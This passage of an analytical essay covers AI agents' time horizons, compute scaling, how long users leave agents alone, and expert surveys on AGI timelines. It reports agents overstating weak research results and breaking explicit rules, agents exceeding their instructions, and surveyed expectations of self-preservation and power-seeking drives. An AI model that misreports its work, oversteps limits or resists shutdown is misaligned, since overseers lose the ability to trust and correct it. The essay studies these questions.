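Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, and a program can check the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in other areas, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, from rougher data. The exponential trends were similar, but the horizons were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so an AI with a horizon of a day in one occupation might have one of a few minutes in another.

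For its software tasks, METR timed people who were new to the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. Kwa's group found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix a few real issues in METR's own code. The agents' results matched the contractors' times. A ten-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the code between half an hour and two hours, and that person usually decides whether to give the job to an agent.

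Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many each task had. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each extra feature lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

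However, agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups from early 2023. The critics are right that METR's horizons overstate what agents can do on typical work, but this evidence doesn't suggest that progress on typical work has stalled. The test contained no very messy tasks, so it is weak evidence about that kind of work.

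The November report also included tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment's group found that models are improving on work that is hard to score. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

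RL's dependence on checkable results probably explains much of this difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and maths. A fourth, in which models write machine-learning code without outside tools, showed no speed-up, though there was little data from before reasoning models for comparison. If checkable results drive the acceleration, the 3.6-month doubling time may apply only to work that has them.

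### How much of the growth comes from computing power

METR plots time horizons against models' release dates, so its graph combines the effects of every kind of scaling with those of better scaffolds. For example, METR had to adapt its own scaffold for OpenAI's o1 models, which at first struggled to use tools. The graph therefore can't show how much of the growth in time horizons is due to scale, in either the narrow or the broad sense.

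Kwa's group classified the reasons for failure in 31 runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, but o1 had done so in only 2. o1 was clearly better at noticing and repairing its mistakes, an ability that the compounding-error argument leaves out. But o1 differs from GPT-4 in several ways, including its RL training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the improvement. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting an answer without checking it.

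Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to isolate how much computing power contributes to the time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by a measure of how efficient the algorithms are. This measure doubles if a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the computing power. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which are themselves limited mainly by computing power.

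From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and the computing power spent on research and training grew at steady exponential rates. Under these assumptions, that can only happen if the two are linked by a power law:

horizon ∝ (training compute × algorithmic efficiency)^γ

Halving the growth rate of computing power would therefore halve the growth rate of horizons, and the paper uses this to project how far a slowdown would delay longer horizons.

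To test the power law, the researchers used two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within each family differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. They mostly inferred the horizons from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, the plot of horizon against training compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope for both families. They estimated the exponent γ at about 0.45. Ten times the training compute would then multiply the horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon would take about 4.6 times as much compute. This is the closest result so far to a scaling law for the length of task an agent can finish.

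The evidence that larger models can complete longer tasks is also fragile. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, because it comes from only two model families and the trend flattens somewhat among the largest models. Adjusting for how much data each model trained on removes part of the flattening. Both families also date from 2024, before agentic training became routine, so the test mostly concerns the scale of pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that size barely helped the same Qwen2.5 models explore a database on their own. Larger models may be able to complete longer tasks that someone else has defined without being much better at defining tasks themselves.

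The paper also estimates that algorithms became about 3.5 times more efficient each year, with a confidence interval from roughly 2 to 37. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. On the central estimates, computing power and better algorithms each account for about half of the growth in horizons. The half from algorithms counts as scaling only if experiments, rather than researchers' ideas, are the bottleneck. This assumption seems to make only a small difference to the result. When Whitfill's group added the number of researchers to the equations, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

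But the simple model has trouble explaining why the doubling time then fell from seven months to 3.6. That would have required computing power to grow about 19-fold a year, up from about 4.5-fold. In OpenAI's own projections, which the paper used, computing power grows at close to the old rate until about 2028. If spending has roughly followed those projections, something else must account for much of the acceleration, and RL on long tasks is the most obvious candidate.

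AI itself may also be speeding up AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and its guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no such feedback loop, and say explicitly that their results hold only until one begins.

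### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI has published the most detail about how well agents do its own researchers' work. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

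OpenAI published further measurements in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. Results varied a lot by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

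In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) uses these measurements and similar ones from Google to argue that METR-based forecasts badly overstate what agents can do. Naam compares the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success. An extrapolation from METR's results gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's in-house estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about nine minutes.

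That comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. METR's November measurement was 27 hours at 50% success. If the horizon at 80% is still about a quarter of that, it would be about seven hours, or roughly 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam gets a similar ratio, 33, by comparing matched models. A gap of about thirtyfold is still very large, but it is stronger evidence for METR's own warnings about clean tasks than for the claim that the measurements are wrong.

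OpenAI's two results also don't fit METR's 2025 curve. On that curve, an agent that is 80% reliable on 12-minute tasks should complete only about a fifth of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of tasks around that length. If both results describe similar agents, success on real work depends less on task length than it does in METR's tests. An agent can fail a ten-minute request because the request was vague, left out something everyone on the team knows, or was impossible. Longer horizons wouldn't fix those failures, and some of them aren't the agent's fault.

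Reliability also has several parts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) draw on the engineering of aircraft and other safety-critical systems to ask whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes in its instructions or surroundings, can predict when it will fail, and keeps its failures minor. An agent's average success rate is a poor guide to any of these qualities. Two agents might both succeed at 90% of tasks, but if one leaves a failed task unfinished and the other deletes the customer's data, only the first is a sensible choice for unattended work. The researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

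### Six days of open-ended research

METR's hardest judgment tasks are still fairly narrow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents entire research projects, based on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each project, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional credit for graphics chips, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

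The agents did all the engineering without help. Their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, then presented weak negative results as real findings.

The agents also made poor use of their time, money and feedback. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. Both finished with time left and more than half of the money for AI models unspent. Kirgis's group had told them to get feedback from AI reviewers. These reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also broke explicit rules about the length of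 the paper.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, had argued publicly that AI would spread slowly. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so a poor choice of model or scaffold probably didn't cause them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

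The experiment illustrates why running time is a poor measure of ability. The agents worked for days without anyone stepping in, and no engineering problem stopped them. They failed because they either couldn't detect that their work wasn't good enough, or detected it and didn't start again. Everitt and colleagues found something similar in 2025, when models that could measure blocks accurately didn't make the effort to do so. As in most of the earlier experiments, someone else had chosen the question the agents worked on.

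### How long people leave agents alone

METR lets its agents do almost anything inside the test environment, so its tests measure ability with permission held fixed. In ordinary use, both ability and permission vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, is the best evidence so far on how much permission people give.

A turn in Claude Code starts when the user sends a message and ends when the agent stops. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

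This growth was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* takes this as a sign that better models aren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more, or learned to give it larger jobs. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

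To support this, the study contrasts METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is how long the task would take a person, while the Claude Code figure is how long the agent ran. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of its work corresponds to three and a half hours of human work, which closes most of the gap. The typical turn, 45 seconds, would still correspond to only about four minutes. Even that may reflect users' need for help with small tasks, such as renaming a variable, more than how long they are willing to let the agent run.

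The share of sessions run with full automatic approval measures permission more directly. It was about 20% among new users, who had fewer than 50 sessions, and over 40% among those with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, which is roughly the kind of oversight Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. However, the comparison is between different people, and those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

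Agents can also become more capable while people give them more freedom. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's own staff gave it doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These users build the product and know its weaknesses, so other companies may not see the same improvement. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026 reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so heavy use doesn't mean that people have left the agent to work alone.

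AI companies have disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, which gives users a reason to withhold permission even when an agent can do the job.

### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to an MIT Sloan article in September. If agents were taking over whole projects, the number of finished products should rise about as fast as the amount of code.

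Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human approval, could explain a gap like this. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and people spend the rest deciding what to build, reviewing changes, testing with customers and fixing what they find. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the team can make about 30% more releases. Longer time horizons would help if people do the remaining work because agents can't, but much less if agents already could and companies won't let them. The release figures alone don't show which is the case.

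## Surveys that ask when machines will match people

Since 2012, several groups have asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do nearly everything people do. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led the best-known series, with surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the 2023 survey was then the latest with published results. Its respondents answered before reasoning models and coding agents were anything like they are now, so the dates they gave are best read as a record of opinion at the time.

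### Surveys from 2012 to 2023

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One group had attended a conference on AGI, and another consisted of the most cited AI authors. Later surveys were less selective and went to all, or a random sample, of the researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran one in 2019. AI Impacts drew on two conferences in its 2016 and 2022 surveys, and on five conferences and a journal in 2023.

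| Year | Survey | Replies | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 21% | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 20% | Almost every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 17% | As in 2016 | 2060 |
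| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016 | 2047 |

Only the AI Impacts rows are directly comparable, because they share a definition. The forecast date in those rows hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The change in who received the survey doesn't explain this shift. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that in 2023, authors from the two original conferences gave almost the same date as everyone else.

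Expectations for particular tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing a Top 40 song, and the predicted dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average. This is partly because respondents already expected most of them soon, and a date only eight years away can't move 13 years earlier.

Opinion has probably shifted again since 2023, when 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is unclear.

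### What "unaided" includes

AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Because the machines must be "unaided", the definition requires autonomy in the sense of being able to work without help. AI Impacts also tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine could meet the definition without being permitted to do anything. The definition also doesn't require a machine to have goals of its own.

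Because the definition combines capability with working unaided, the answers can't show how researchers think the two are related. A researcher who expects machines to do every task under supervision by 2035, but not without it until 2047, would give the same answer as one who expects both in 2047.

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, including seven new ones that the machine must complete without further human input after the initial request. One is to build a website that handles payments. Another is to run a study on a machine learning research question and write a paper that a leading conference could accept. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 a well-resourced lab could build a system able to create the payment website, and at least even odds for each of the 39 tasks except six within ten years. Four of those six are among the seven unaided tasks: writing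 the research paper, replicating someone else's, wiring a house, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

This hints that researchers in 2023 expected long unaided work to come late. But these four tasks are also hard in themselves, and the survey didn't include supervised versions for comparison. The date for the research paper may also have been too late, since the agents in Kirgis's 2026 experiment could already do the engineering for such a paper, though they couldn't do the research well enough. More generally, Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts' forecasts over the past 18 months have been too slow.

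### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor". An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and labour is fully automated when every occupation meets that standard. AI Impacts also told respondents to this question to think about feasibility, not adoption.

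The two dates should be close. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and explaining risks to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what would be left of the job. If anything, full automation should come first, because many tasks aren't part of any occupation.

| 2023 survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
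|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap at 50% is 69 years, and it was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average.

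Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group with the occupation question had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, before giving a date for full automation. Having just thought of the hardest case, they may well have given a later date. "Every task" doesn't bring any particular task to mind, so it may be easier to imagine machines doing them all.

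Respondents may also find it hard to think about a job without thinking about who would allow a machine to do it. A surgeon's job involves a licence, legal responsibility and patients' trust as well as a set of tasks. If respondents considered these things despite the instructions, the 2116 date partly reflects when they expect machines to be allowed to do the work. This is speculation, but asking the occupation question twice, once about feasibility and once about adoption, could test it.

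The averaging method may also widen the gap. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages all the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. If 30% of respondents think full automation is many centuries away, the average can't reach 50% until the year by which the other 70% give it, on average, about a 71% chance of having happened. A minority with very distant dates can therefore make the published date decades later, while hardly affecting the date for a 10% chance. That would fit the much smaller gap of ten years at 10%.

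### Asking for a year or for a probability

A subtler change in wording also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would be until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both are ways of asking for the same probability curve, but the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

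Despite this problem, it is fairly safe to conclude that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because even the later of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. The conclusion that they expected it in 2047 is much less safe.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 25 years at a constant rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because the areas people work in don't add up to every human task, and most respondents thought progress in their area had sped up.

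### What researchers thought drove progress

Researchers who give the same date for HLMI may disagree about how it will happen. One might answer 2047 because they expect scaling to reach HLMI gradually, and another because they expect scaling to stall and a new method to take 20 years. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents which route they expected, but the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, later asked researchers about scaling directly.

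The closest question in the AI Impacts survey is about past progress. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, funding, work on training datasets, progress in algorithms, or the fall in the cost of computing. They thought that all five mattered, and that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most.

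The comparison behind this apparent support for scale was uneven. For computing, "half" meant half the fall in price on a logarithmic scale. If the same money bought 100 times as much computing power by the end of the period, respondents had to imagine that it bought only ten times as much. This is a tenfold cut, whereas halving the funding is a twofold cut, and computing might have come first for this reason alone. Grace and colleagues also received suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some people misunderstood the question. The question was also about AI progress in general, and a researcher could credit computing power with most of that progress while doubting that more computing power would produce agents able to work alone.

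Respondents were divided on whether AI would speed up its own development. They judged an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 people, 29% thought the argument was probably right, 47% thought it probably wrong, and the rest gave it about an even chance.

### Seeking power

One question in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts relates more directly to whether AI will have goals that nobody assigned. AI Impacts listed 11 traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have each one in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. About 650 people answered, and they disagreed widely on every trait.

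This is mild evidence that researchers were more doubtful about power-seeking than about the other traits. But respondents tended to doubt it even though a single power-seeking system would have been enough. The wording also doesn't mention where the goal comes from. It covers both an agent that a government told to win control of a rival's computer networks and one that did so to avoid being switched off, an aim nobody gave it.

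The other question was about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It combines the main claim of instrumental convergence with the separate claim that an AI's objective may leave out things people care about, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 5% said it wasn't a real problem. However, someone who worries about badly specified objectives but doubts that AI will try to preserve itself could easily have given the same answer as someone who accepts both claims.

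### Sampling, framing and Grace's replies

A common criticism of these surveys is that few people respond. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that this is normal for a survey sent to around 20,000 people, and that a similar survey in 2025 had a response rate of only 4%. But a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who decline hold different views from those who take part.

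Comparing respondents with non-respondents is a better way to check whether non-response skewed the results. AI Impacts looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, which matters because companies build the largest models. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. Most of these differences had no statistically significant connection with the dates people gave. An exception was that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They were also somewhat less likely to respond, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

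Some critics suspect that people worried about AI were especially keen to take part. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Grace adds that only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little about these effects, the median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as among all respondents. This is a strong defence of the survey's figures on risk, but it is less relevant to the forecast dates, which Grace's reply didn't break down this way.

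Grace's replies also don't address selection that happens before anyone is invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may include too many researchers optimistic about the field's potential. People who think AI has a great future are more likely to make a career of it, and payments or reminders can't correct for that.

Grace largely agrees with the critics about framing. Grace's reply lists experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions as the first of the survey's serious limitations and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Grace argues that they are still worth having because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and informed people's guesses are often better than unstated ones. Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual mistakes, but not the effect of a question that pushes everyone's answer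 in the same direction. In 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the average by 69 years. Surveying more people wouldn't fix this, but asking the same people both questions and having them explain any difference might.

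## Surveys on whether scaling suffices and whether AI will have its own goals

AI Impacts mostly asked researchers when machines would match people. Other surveys covered whether scaling will be enough to achieve this, and whether advanced AI will have goals that nobody gave it. Most researchers who answered doubted that scaling would be enough, but they disagreed much more about whether AI would have its own goals.

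### Whether scaling will produce AGI

AAAI (2025) surveyed AI researchers for a report on the future of the field, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students. In the best-known result, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (wording as quoted by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

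Journalists have interpreted "current AI approaches" differently. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* took it to mean large language models, which could include any amount of reinforcement learning after pretraining. TechSpot took it to mean adding computing power and data to current models, which sounds closer to what scaling meant in 2020. Respondents could have had either in mind, since reasoning models were then only months old.

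AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) tried to define a similar phrase. It counted techniques that people already knew and that needed no "qualitatively new ideas", but acknowledged that this was imprecise. Reinforcement learning was already a dominant method in 2019, so by this standard, training agents on week-long tasks would probably count as a current approach. Stuart Russell, who helped write the AAAI report, seems to have had something narrower in mind. TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* quotes him as saying that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued. The 76% is therefore fairly good evidence that these researchers didn't expect larger text predictors to become AGI, but much weaker evidence about scaling in the broad 2026 sense.

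The question also asked about AGI, not autonomy. A researcher could expect scaling to produce agents that complete a month of programming unaided, and still answer "very unlikely" because those agents couldn't do physical tasks such as fixing a sink. However, some doubts about AGI probably also apply to long unaided work. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists abilities the panel found weak in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events. An agent would need all of these for a year-long job.

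It isn't certain that all 475 people answered this question, although Live Science presents the result that way. AAAI let respondents choose topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit rules and logic. Today's language models use few such techniques, so anyone who holds that view has reason to doubt that scaling these models will produce AGI.

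Researchers had doubts about scaling before ChatGPT, too. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, in May and June 2022. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AGI was an important concern and on whether solving NLP problems required building in knowledge of how language is structured. They also predicted how their colleagues would answer, and greatly overestimated how many believed that scaling could solve real-world problems, which was a minority view. Scaled-up models have since become the standard solution to many of the problems these researchers worked on, so the majority was not necessarily right.

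Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found similar doubts using a differently worded statement. Only 27% of respondents agreed that "existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI". Field set a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. But "can produce" is a weaker claim than "is likely to produce", and "existing paradigms" leaves room for many improvements besides scale.

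Researchers can have these doubts without thinking AGI is far away. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, and 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The survey gave no definition of AGI and no date, so a researcher who expects someone to find a better method could agree and still doubt that scaling is enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls such people "paradigm shift advocates" and notes that some of them expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, after targeted improvements to today's methods.

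### What AAAI members said about agents

The AAAI report's chapter on agents describes them as partly or fully autonomous systems that pursue their users' goals. Since the late 1980s, researchers have studied how groups of such agents should negotiate, share tasks and form teams, often using game theory, the mathematics of how self-interested parties interact. The chapter says that this research has had fewer applications than its founders hoped, and that robust autonomous systems capable of long-term reasoning had not fully arrived.

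In this tradition, engineers build autonomy into a system by deciding how its parts communicate and who gives it goals. The survey questions reflect this. When asked where groups of agents built on language models could be useful, 69% of respondents chose collaborative problem-solving and 54% chose distributed decision-making. The published results don't include a question about whether larger models will work alone for longer.

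All but one of the percentages in this chapter are consistent with 167 respondents, which suggests that only about a third of the full sample answered these questions. Of these respondents, 60% saw a mismatch between a language model's general knowledge and what a particular system needs, 59% were concerned that people can't interpret what the models do, and 51% were concerned about security. The last two concerns are reasons to limit what an agent is allowed to do, even if it becomes very capable.

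### Whether AI will have goals of its own

Severin Field's survey is the most direct evidence on what AI researchers think about AI's goals. Field invited 1,090 people and 111 took part, mostly doctoral students and people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. They rated nine statements, four of which are relevant here, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, academics | Average, industry | Average, safety researchers |
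|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |

About half of respondents expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 37% expected it to remain a tool. Some of the other 63% chose the neutral answer, so not all of them expected AI to have its own goals.

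The statement about self-preservation is also a poor test of belief in instrumental convergence, in which an agent protects itself only because doing so helps it achieve a goal it already has. Someone who accepts that argument might still disagree with the statement because of the word "spontaneously". The statement doesn't mention scaling, so someone could agree with it while thinking that "sufficiently advanced" AI will need an entirely new design.

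One respondent wrote that language models have no motivations of their own and that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal", meaning that either can exist without the other. Drexler made a similar argument in 2019, and the position would remain coherent however capable the models became.

The AAAI report's chapter on safety, led by Russell and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, takes the opposite view. It calls self-preservation and acquiring resources "logical necessities" for pursuing almost any objective. That seems too strong, given Gallow's point that a resource can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting. AAAI's summary of members' answers on safety covers concerns such as misinformation and privacy, so it doesn't show how many members agree with the chapter's claim.

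### Familiarity with the arguments

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. Few knew much about instrumental convergence, the main argument for expecting AI to have self-preservation drives, though far more expected such drives. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the remaining 16% presumably knew a little. The paper's abstract mistakenly states that only 21% had heard of it.

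People who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well were less likely to think that future AI would be a tool without goals (29%, compared with 41% of the others). Field suggests that much scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. Only around 20 people knew the idea this well, so the difference of 12 percentage points amounts to two or three of them.

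In an experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Russell and one by Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of how long exposure to the arguments would affect opinions, and the groups were so small that Field could have missed a modest effect. But the result doesn't support the idea that researchers are sceptical mainly because nobody has explained the argument to them.

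### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field concludes that AI experts hold two worldviews. Experts with the "AI as controllable tool" view think AI won't have its own goals, that people can turn it off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Those with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expect AI to have self-preservation drives and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

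The evidence for these groups is a diagram of which answers tend to go together. Field chose the statements with the strongest correlations for the diagram, and linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. A correlation of 0.25 is weak. If half of people agreed with each of two statements correlated at 0.25, someone who knew a person's answer to one could guess their answer to the other correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

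Correlated answers also don't show that people fall into two groups. Height and weight are correlated, but most people aren't either tall and heavy or short and light. To show two groups, Field would have needed to find that respondents form two clusters with few people in between. The averages in the table suggest that many are in between. People in industry leaned towards thinking both that AI will be a tool without goals or drives and that drives for self-preservation will emerge, although these answers belong to opposite worldviews.

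A few safety researchers may account for part of the pattern. They made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten of 111 people, but their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated these statements. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, England, where Field was also a fellow, and their answers were far from everyone else's. Those seven people alone would produce a correlation of slightly over 0.1 between thinking that people exaggerate the risks and thinking that people can always turn AI off, even if the two views were unrelated among the other respondents.

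It would be easy to remove the safety researchers and recalculate the correlations to see how much their inclusion matters. Until someone does, the two worldviews are best treated as a plausible description of the extremes. The survey doesn't show that most researchers hold either view, though it makes sense that someone who sees AI as ordinary software would worry little about being able to turn it off.

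### From assistant to autonomous researcher

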